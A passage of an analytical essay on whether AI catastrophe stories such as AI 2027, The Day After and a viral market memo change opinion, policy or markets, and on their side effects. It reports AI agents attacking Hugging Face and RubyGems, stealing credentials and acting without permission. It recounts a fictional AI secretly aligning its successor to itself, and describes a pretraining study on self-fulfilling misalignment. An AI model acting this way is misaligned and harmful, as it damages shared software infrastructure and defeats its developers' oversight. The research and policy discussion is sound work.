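There is even less evidence that such stories change behaviour. In an experiment on climate change, American parents received personalised letters that AI had written as if from the future. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports that the letters increased parents' empathy but not their sense of personal connection to the problem, and that there was no consistent evidence that parents behaved differently. People in the As-If Machine experiments did feel closer to the issue, perhaps because they wrote part of the story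 rather than only receiving it.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), the campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues also argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find nothing about themselves in stories of extinction.

In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who registered their reactions on dials. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with all of them. It began with familiar problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then moved on to the attack on Hugging Face, then catastrophe, and finally what government could do. Starting with familiar problems makes sense, because people worry much more about AI's present harms than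 about a future catastrophe, political scientists at the University of Zurich found.

Focus groups are small, and dial reactions are weak evidence of how people will vote. The result still makes it harder to credit fiction with a change in public opinion. The central event in the most successful message had actually happened by August 2026, so people didn't need a scenario to imagine it.

### *The Day After*

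On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack and its effects on people in Kansas. Few stories about catastrophe have reached so many people at once. The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* (2023) puts the audience at 100 million, out of about 234 million Americans. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) gives a more cautious figure of over 80 million.

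Many people expected the film to turn the public against the arms race. To find out, researchers telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. Crossen and colleagues did not find the large shift in attitudes people had predicted.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. They studied how much people thought about nuclear war and whether people believed their own political actions could help prevent one. They concluded that reports of the opinion polls had given the wrong impression of the film's impact.

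The two findings are compatible, since a film can make people think about nuclear war without changing their opinion of missiles. The timing of the surveys may also matter. ABC's publicity, advance screenings and a public argument about whether to show the film had drawn wide attention to it long before the broadcast. People interviewed by telephone that evening, before the film aired, might already have been thinking about it for weeks. Interviewing people two weeks earlier avoids some of this problem, but it leaves more time for other news to affect their answers.

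The film also followed a wave of public fear. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, notes that Americans' expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and was already falling when ABC showed the film. The same fear probably helped get the film made and attract its audience, so a rise in anti-nuclear activity around that time would not be good evidence that the film caused the rise.

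The case that such stories change policy rests on one viewer, President Reagan, who saw *The Day After* at Camp David about a month before the public did. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in a work also titled *The Day After*, connects the film to Reagan's turn from confrontation with the Soviet Union towards negotiation, which historians call his reversal, and argues that it made the world safer for a time.

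The rest of the diary entry makes this less certain. As Mental Floss quotes it, Reagan concluded that America must do everything it could "to have a deterrent" and make sure a nuclear war never happened. That was already his justification for building up America's nuclear forces, and he had said publicly in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. The film seems to have strengthened a belief he held before he saw it.

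Other events that autumn could have influenced Reagan. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. According to *Representation and Commemoration of the Past*, SimpleStudy's revision notes for schools, Reagan later learned that human error had played a part, and began to wonder what would happen if the Soviets made a similar mistake with nuclear weapons. He signed a major arms treaty only in December 1987, after the Soviet Union had a new leader who also wanted one. To show that the film changed a decision, a historian would need more direct evidence, such as a record of Reagan or an adviser using it as a reason to negotiate.

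### *WarGames* and a question for a general

The evidence is better for another 1983 film, *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched it in June, and a few days later he asked John Vessey, America's highest-ranking military officer, whether something like that could really happen. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, Vessey returned a week later and told the president that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

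This chain of events has fewer gaps than the one from *The Day After* to the arms treaty. The president asked a question because of the film, an official investigated, and a directive on the same subject followed. But the directive came 15 months after the film, and government specialists had been warning about insecure computers since the 1960s, so they might eventually have got their directive without the film. *WarGames* probably helped by making the president curious about a problem that his officials already understood and had some idea how to fix.

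AI scenarios rarely describe a threat that experts agree on and know how to prevent. If a president asked whether the plot of *AI 2027* could really happen, advisers would disagree, and no agency could offer a tested way to prevent it.

### A vice president reads *AI 2027*

About a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in the first few weeks, according to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, and video versions had millions of views. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read the paper and was "worried about this stuff".

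This is evidence that Vance paid attention to the story and weaker evidence that he believed it. He did not say which part worried him or whether he had worried before. There is no public record that he changed a decision because of it, and the administration he belongs to has since rejected a slowdown and gone to court against state AI laws. He may have been persuaded but failed to convince the president. Or he may have drawn a different lesson from the one Kokotajlo and colleagues intended, because a reader who already fears China can take the story as a reason to win the AI race.

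Other politicians began to talk about similar dangers in 2025. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party at which Representative Jill Tokuda raised superintelligence as an existential threat. Her colleague Raja Krishnamoorthi announced that he was working on a bill that would require artificial general intelligence to follow human values. In Transformer's view, such a discussion would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. *AI 2027* had come out that April, but the timing doesn't show that it prompted these statements. New AI products had also come out, and Tokuda was responding to a witness at the hearing.

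### The Senate hearing

Kokotajlo's testimony before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 is weak evidence that *AI 2027* reached lawmakers. The hearing was titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", and the breach at Hugging Face dominated it, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The hearing took place almost 18 months after *AI 2027* was published, but only ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the attack.

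Kokotajlo did not mention *AI 2027* in his five-minute talk. He introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster who had lost confidence in the company and now led a small research nonprofit (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He used the roughly one thousand agents that attacked Hugging Face to explain what might come next. If companies automated AI research, he said, they would have swarms hundreds of times larger, and humans would be like the board of directors of a company whose entire staff was AI. In the story, OpenBrain's employees are in much the same position with Agent-4. Senators therefore heard the story's ideas, but as an interpretation of something that had already happened.

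He asked for the AI industry to become much more transparent and for companies to spend less of their computing power on AI research, perhaps 10 percent instead of about half. He drew on fiction here too, comparing METR's restricted investigation at OpenAI to visiting Jurassic Park to look into one worker's death without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, instead used the hearing to promote a future bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Liability suits what happened to Hugging Face, a company that can identify who harmed it and sue, much better than it suits the plot of *AI 2027*. This suggests that the incident influenced his proposal more than the scenario did, though liability is also a familiar idea that any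 lawyer in Congress might propose.

Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Several senators supported more public reporting of AI incidents. Chris Painter, the president of METR, had also asked for that, so their support can't be traced to Kokotajlo alone.

The same explanation applies to other activity that autumn. Semafor reported that Senator Bernie Sanders planned an expert briefing after the recent security incidents and was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence. In October Kokotajlo testified again, this time to the New York City Council. RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026) connects the scrutiny of AI companies to news of models that had reached the internet and acted without permission.

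Scenarios may still have had an effect that is hard to see. When an incident surprises politicians, they look for people who can explain it, and Kokotajlo had spent years describing AI systems that escape their developers' control. His reputation for forecasting, which he owes largely to his scenarios, may have helped get him invited to the hearing about OpenAI. But he would have been an attractive witness anyway, as a former OpenAI employee who had given up a great deal of money to be free to criticise the company.

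### Scenarios inside the British government

The British government's AI scenarios are meant for a much smaller audience and are designed to change decisions. The Government Office for Science published the latest set on 15 June 2026, but its announcement doesn't name any department that changed a plan, budget or draft law as a result.

Some officials may still have changed their minds because of a scenario. If an official drops a weak proposal after testing it against "Take-Off", the public is unlikely to find out, because civil servants seldom publish the ideas they abandon. The same secrecy makes it easy to overstate the scenarios' influence, since a department can hold a workshop, praise the discussion and carry on with the plan it already had. Officials could test that influence by writing down their preferred policy before the exercise and comparing it with their choice a few months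 later. They would also need a similar team that had not used the scenarios for comparison, because an event such as the Medicare breach could change everybody's mind in the meantime.

### The memo that moved the market

Investors reacted far more quickly to "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay that the investment research firm Citrini Research published on Sunday 22 February 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028. In this imagined future, AI agents have replaced large numbers of office workers, who can no longer afford to spend as they used to, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen by 38 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). The essay uses the same method as *AI 2027*, but the danger it describes is economic and involves no AI takeover.

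The next day the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell by more than 800 points, and only 27 percent of stocks rose. DePorre (2026), in *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*, blamed the fall mainly on the memo, although the memo stated clearly that it was not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously wrote that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

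Tariffs were another possible cause of the fall. President Trump was trying to preserve his, and the financial media spent most of that Monday blaming the dispute. *More Than Citrini, Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now*, published on TheStreet Pro like DePorre's column, attributed some of the damage to tariffs but more of it to fear of AI.

The kinds of companies affected give some support to that view. *This Citrini Research Article Is Driving the Market Sell Off* (2026), by the investment blogger Kelvin Learns Investing, lists the software firms ServiceNow and Salesforce, the delivery company DoorDash, and Visa and Mastercard among those that fell. The Independent's *Doomsday AI report goes viral* (2026) also connects the memo to falls in technology and financial shares. A tax on imported goods doesn't obviously explain why investors would sell software and payment companies. But investors'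 fears about AI had already hit several other industries before the memo appeared, so it may have affected when they sold more than whether they sold.

Of all the AI cases, this one has the best evidence of a changed decision but rather little evidence of changed belief. A trader who thinks the memo is nonsense still has a reason to sell if other traders are about to panic. Within days Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms, published a rebuttal that accused the memo of ignoring basic economics, but even someone who agreed with all of it could have made money by selling on Monday morning. Selling a share also takes seconds and needs nobody else's consent, whereas a senator convinced by *AI 2027* needs a majority to pass a law.

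The reaction also surprised Citrini's founder. GMT8 Press' *The founder of Citrini expressed shock over its AI prediction* (2026) reports that he said he would never have released the memo for free if he had known it could affect the stock market.

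## What harm can a catastrophe story do?

People who write about AI catastrophes can have effects they don't intend, just as Citrini's founder moved the stock market without meaning to. Critics accuse them of helping to sell AI, distracting the public from its present harms and encouraging governments to race. Much of this criticism appeared in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts had 142 million views within about 36 hours, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His warning had hardly any plot, so the reaction to it is only a rough guide to what a full scenario might do.

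### Free advertising

In an article for GZERO Media, the political scientist Ian Bremmer argues that AI companies gain by describing their models as all-powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public while spending huge sums, much of them borrowed, on data centres. Alarm makes the product more exciting to investors, and a call to slow down suits a company that is struggling to finance and build its data centres. Bremmer thinks the executives' concern is real but mixed with self-interest. He expects AI to cause crises, such as waves of cyberattacks, but not to end civilisation.

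In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison shows why fear is an odd way to advertise. Nobody would buy the truck, and a government would probably order a recall. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* similarly concludes that a product this dangerous should be withdrawn.

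The Washington Times (2026) reports that Coxon insisted his warning was not a marketing stunt and that executives express more fear in private than in the press. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he had also left Anthropic before his shares vested, so he would not profit if his words raised the company's value. He therefore had no financial motive, but the executives who agreed with him may have had one. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an otherwise hostile article, Lennard (2026) concedes that AI shares fell in the days that followed, though a few days of trading prove little.

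Better evidence comes from OpenAI's response to an incident it could have used to frighten people. Independent researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a store of code that programmers use across the software industry. They said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials. OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign", according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. A company that wanted to advertise its models through fear would have had little reason to play this down.

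Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who sincerely feared AI gave its developers "essentially free publicity" by insisting that it was about to change the world. This criticism could apply to *AI 2027*, whose authors want AI companies to slow down. But Marcus doesn't estimate how much investment the warnings attracted. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid development that followed made people worry. If so, interest in AI and fear of it grew together, but the fear didn't cause the investment.

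### Attention to present harms

Lennard's main complaint is that talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the harms AI already causes, whether or not executives believe what they say. She finds the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and support for banning AI from classrooms were growing when the executives spoke. Hanna and Bender made a similar case in 2023 in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords has also said that apocalyptic fears are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. The Lords added that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

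Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such stories distract individual readers. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a few opening lines. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the result.

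Reading about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It did not lower their belief that AI could cause immediate harm, and in the first study it raised that belief by 0.18 points. The only hint that it distracted readers from immediate harms came in the second study, where they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 preregistered hypotheses, and the larger third study did not reproduce it.

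These experiments are good evidence that readers don't have a fixed amount of worry to share out, but much weaker evidence about legislators. Someone filling in a survey can rate every danger highly, while a committee has limited days for hearings and a regulator has limited staff. A committee could spend all its time on superintelligence even if none of its members had become less worried about fraud. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments don't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

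To test whether catastrophe warnings draw policymakers' attention away from other AI harms, researchers would have to count hearings, bills and grants on those harms before and after a surge of warnings, and allow for everything else that had changed in AI. Single examples can be read either way. President Biden's executive order on AI came in late 2023, after many extinction warnings that year, and still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs, but nobody knows what it would have contained without the warnings.

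### Persuading states to race

Marcus also blames the warnings for making governments want AI more. His example is a dispute between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary. Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to let the government use the company's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control, and Hegseth signed a contract with OpenAI instead. Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part" because he had heard that this technology would decide the nation's future. That is a guess about one man's motives, and a defence secretary may want surveillance and drones for other reasons.

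In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already considered the dangers of both talking about a race and running one, including weaker safety precautions and a greater risk of conflict. Talk matters because a competitor has most reason to cut precautions when it believes a rival is close, as in the race model. Chatham House (2023) warned that a government that thinks it is racing might abandon ethical rules when an advantage seems urgent enough, or keep them only to get ahead.

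Beliefs that AI catastrophe stories share did influence American policy, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Under President Biden, key officials came to think that artificial general intelligence was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would dominate the others for good. These beliefs partly explain the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Some of the organisations that shaped the officials' thinking received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. (The same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

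But companies were using the race with China to argue against regulation well before *AI 2027* was published. In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". Several of President Trump's officials dismiss the idea that artificial general intelligence is close, yet his administration still describes AI as a race. People can therefore accept the race story while rejecting the catastrophe story, and the race story would probably have spread without *AI 2027*.

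A scenario can make matters worse if it presents the race as inevitable. Transformer points out that AI+, China's main plan for the technology, does not mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could be self-fulfilling. This may already be happening in a small way. After the Trump administration announced that America was racing for "global dominance" in AI, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the announcement had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards.

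A review in Inference Magazine calls it extremely unrealistic that American officials in *AI 2027* are "jubilant" when their AI seems about to win the race. The reviewer argues that great powers know how dangerous it is to upset nuclear deterrence and would try to check each other's abilities. In September 2026 the real US president refused to slow down, which makes the story look less far-fetched, though he was rejecting a proposal from American companies rather than a Chinese offer of concessions.

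An author can also use the assumptions behind the race to build superintelligence to argue against it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. It concludes that a race to build it would increase the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining democracy. For instance, a state that expects its rival to become unbeatable next year has a reason to attack before then. However, a reader can accept the premise without following the argument to its conclusion.

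### When the date passes

Marcus worries that people who have heard too many false alarms will ignore a real one. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us all*, remembers hearing these predictions when they came from a small fringe group. The writer Andrew Doyle, who takes the warnings about AI seriously, expects many people to group them with failed climate predictions, such as one professor's claim that humans would be extinct by 2026.

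Readers can turn a scenario into a firmer prediction than its authors made. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) states that *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both assert that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. But people survive in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, and its authors considered 2027 only one of several likely years. If an academic can misread the scenario this way, a casual reader who sees only the title surely can too.

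The misreading matters because it decides how much trust an author loses when nothing happens. Coxon put the chance that AI would kill everyone at about 10 percent. If he is right, there is a 90 percent chance that he will look wrong. Take an imaginary reader who is undecided, giving a 50 percent chance that the warning is sound and a 50 percent chance that there is no danger at all. If the date passes quietly, the reader's confidence in a 10 percent warning should become

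(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47,

or about 47 percent, which is hardly a change. But if the reader thought the author had claimed a 90 percent chance of disaster, the calculation is

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09,

and confidence falls to 9 percent. The author has said the same thing in both cases.

Repeated warnings don't seem to have tired the public so far. Fortune (2026) lists earlier alarms, including Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023, Ilya Sutskever's from OpenAI in 2024 and a collective warning by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in July 2026. None had the effect of Coxon's posts. However, most of these people gave no date that has since passed, so their cases don't show what happens after a failed prediction. *AI 2027* would face a harder test if 2027 passed uneventfully, whatever dates its authors now give.

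### Fear and resignation

Two days after Coxon resigned, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had not answered the most essential question: what people were supposed to do.

Psychologists have studied this problem mainly through health warnings. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people who feel able to do something about a threat try to reduce the danger, while people who feel helpless try to reduce their fear, for example by denying the threat or refusing to think about it. A warning about smoking should therefore work better if it comes with a believable way to quit.

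Later evidence supports the advice more than the worry about a backlash. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on fear appeals. Frightening messages generally changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and they worked better when they told people how to respond. The researchers found no circumstances in which such messages backfired.

How far this applies to AI is uncertain. A smoker can stop smoking, but nobody can prevent superintelligence by changing a personal habit. People have to believe that a government could act and that their support would make some difference. This fits the earlier finding that a hopeful message raised support for AI regulation more than a fearful one. Trippenbach and colleagues, who tested messages on 1,063 people, recommend talking about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health instead of extinction. People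 may also already have some idea what to do about these problems or whom to ask for help.

In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* observed that the public had moved on from talk of extinction and was using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. People may have become resigned, but they could just as easily have become bored or found the product useful. Six months later, many members of Congress responded to Coxon by calling for new AI rules, according to Axios. Making rules is their job, so they didn't need him to suggest an action. The lack of one probably matters more for everybody else.

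### The stories that are harder to tell

In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known story about AI, a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible turns all available matter, including people, into paper clips. The story is short and hard to forget. One specialist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Bostrom's and Max Tegmark's wonderful stories make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it poses the greatest risk.

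*WHO and artificial intelligence* borrows a distinction between "strong" narratives, such as those about superintelligence or conscious machines, and "weak" ones about specific uses of AI. It reports that strong narratives dominate both academic writing and public debate. A gradual loss of human influence, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe it, has a different disadvantage as a story. It may end just as dramatically, but it happens in small steps, such as a ministry automating another office, and has no villain, no AI escape and no single decisive day.

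Neglecting such pathways could lead to bad policy. A legislature that considered only an AI takeover might fund tests of whether AI systems deceive people and better ways to switch them off. Neither would help much if the systems did exactly what each ministry and company asked, but people still lost their influence because institutions no longer needed them.

The neglected pathways may also include harms that critics of catastrophe stories want discussed. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's AI, without any takeover, could worsen other threats to humanity's survival through its effects on politics and society. On that view, work on present harms may also reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and the dispute over which deserves attention matters less.

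There is little direct evidence that one story displaces another. Interviews with specialists show what frustrates them, and a count of narratives shows which are popular, but neither shows what readers would have thought about otherwise. Hoes and Gilardi's result gives some reason to doubt that displacement happens, since fear of extinction did not reduce concern about immediate harms. But they did not ask about slow loss of control, which people can't stay worried about if nobody has described it to them.

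### Stories as training data

Language models learn to predict text, and that text includes stories about AI systems that lie to their makers. A model told to act as an AI assistant might therefore predict that an AI assistant lies. The researcher Alex Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment in 2025. If it happens, a story meant to warn people about Agent-4 could make a future model slightly more like it.

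Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most of the material about AI filtered out. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in risky situations. The artificial documents included imitation news articles, research papers and science fiction.

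The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. An AI had written these situations from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, much as Agent-4 does with Agent-5, secretly loyal to the model's own values. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first column of results but not those in the second.

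| What the model learned from | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misaligned AI had a modest effect that did not extend to other situations. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so these documents moved the model from a slight preference for good behaviour to no clear preference. Removing text about AI helped more, but the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, so the improvement doesn't show how much harm catastrophe stories do. Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect.

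Developers train a model further before releasing it, partly to make it safer. After a simple version of this training, the model that had seen good examples still made far fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one, 9 percent compared with 34 percent when both were told to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model that had seen extra bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away. But Tice and colleagues found a lasting increase in misaligned choices when they added the bad examples in other ways.

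These models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and were far smaller and weaker than frontier models. They chose between two written options and did not carry out long tasks with real tools. Each version was trained only once, because repeating the runs would have cost too much. The researchers wrote an average of 2,780 bad examples for each situation, whereas a scenario on a website is one document, even if thousands of people discuss it. The experiment gives developers a reason to choose training text carefully, but it is a weak reason for authors to stop writing about AI that goes wrong.

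### Writing with these harms in mind

An author who wants to avoid these harms can publish several contrasting stories, including one in which people lose influence slowly and one in which a government prevents a disaster. The good ending should include an AI that sees a chance to deceive people and doesn't take it. Many of Tice and colleagues' most useful training documents contained such a scene. The scene also gives frightened readers some idea of what success would look like.

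Several stories can also inflate readers' probability estimates, as they did for Tetlock's experts, so the author should state a probability for each outcome and a range for each date. According to the review in Inference Magazine, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* gave an 80 percent range of one month to four years for a single step, making an AI coder cheap and fast enough. The story had to use one value, but the author can print the range next to the event.

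Readers also need to know which parts are real. A general disclaimer is not enough, since the Citrini memo had one and traders still sold. It would be more useful to label each important claim, where it appears, as something that has happened, an extended trend or an invention. A politician could then see that a Chinese government determined to win at any cost is an assumption of the plot. The labels will make the story less absorbing, and readers may forget them sooner than the plot.

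Finally, the author should name something that the intended reader can do. A legislator who reads the story of the federal AI office, for example, could write a bill that bans internal use of a model until the office approves it. A voter could ask a candidate whether she would support such a bill.
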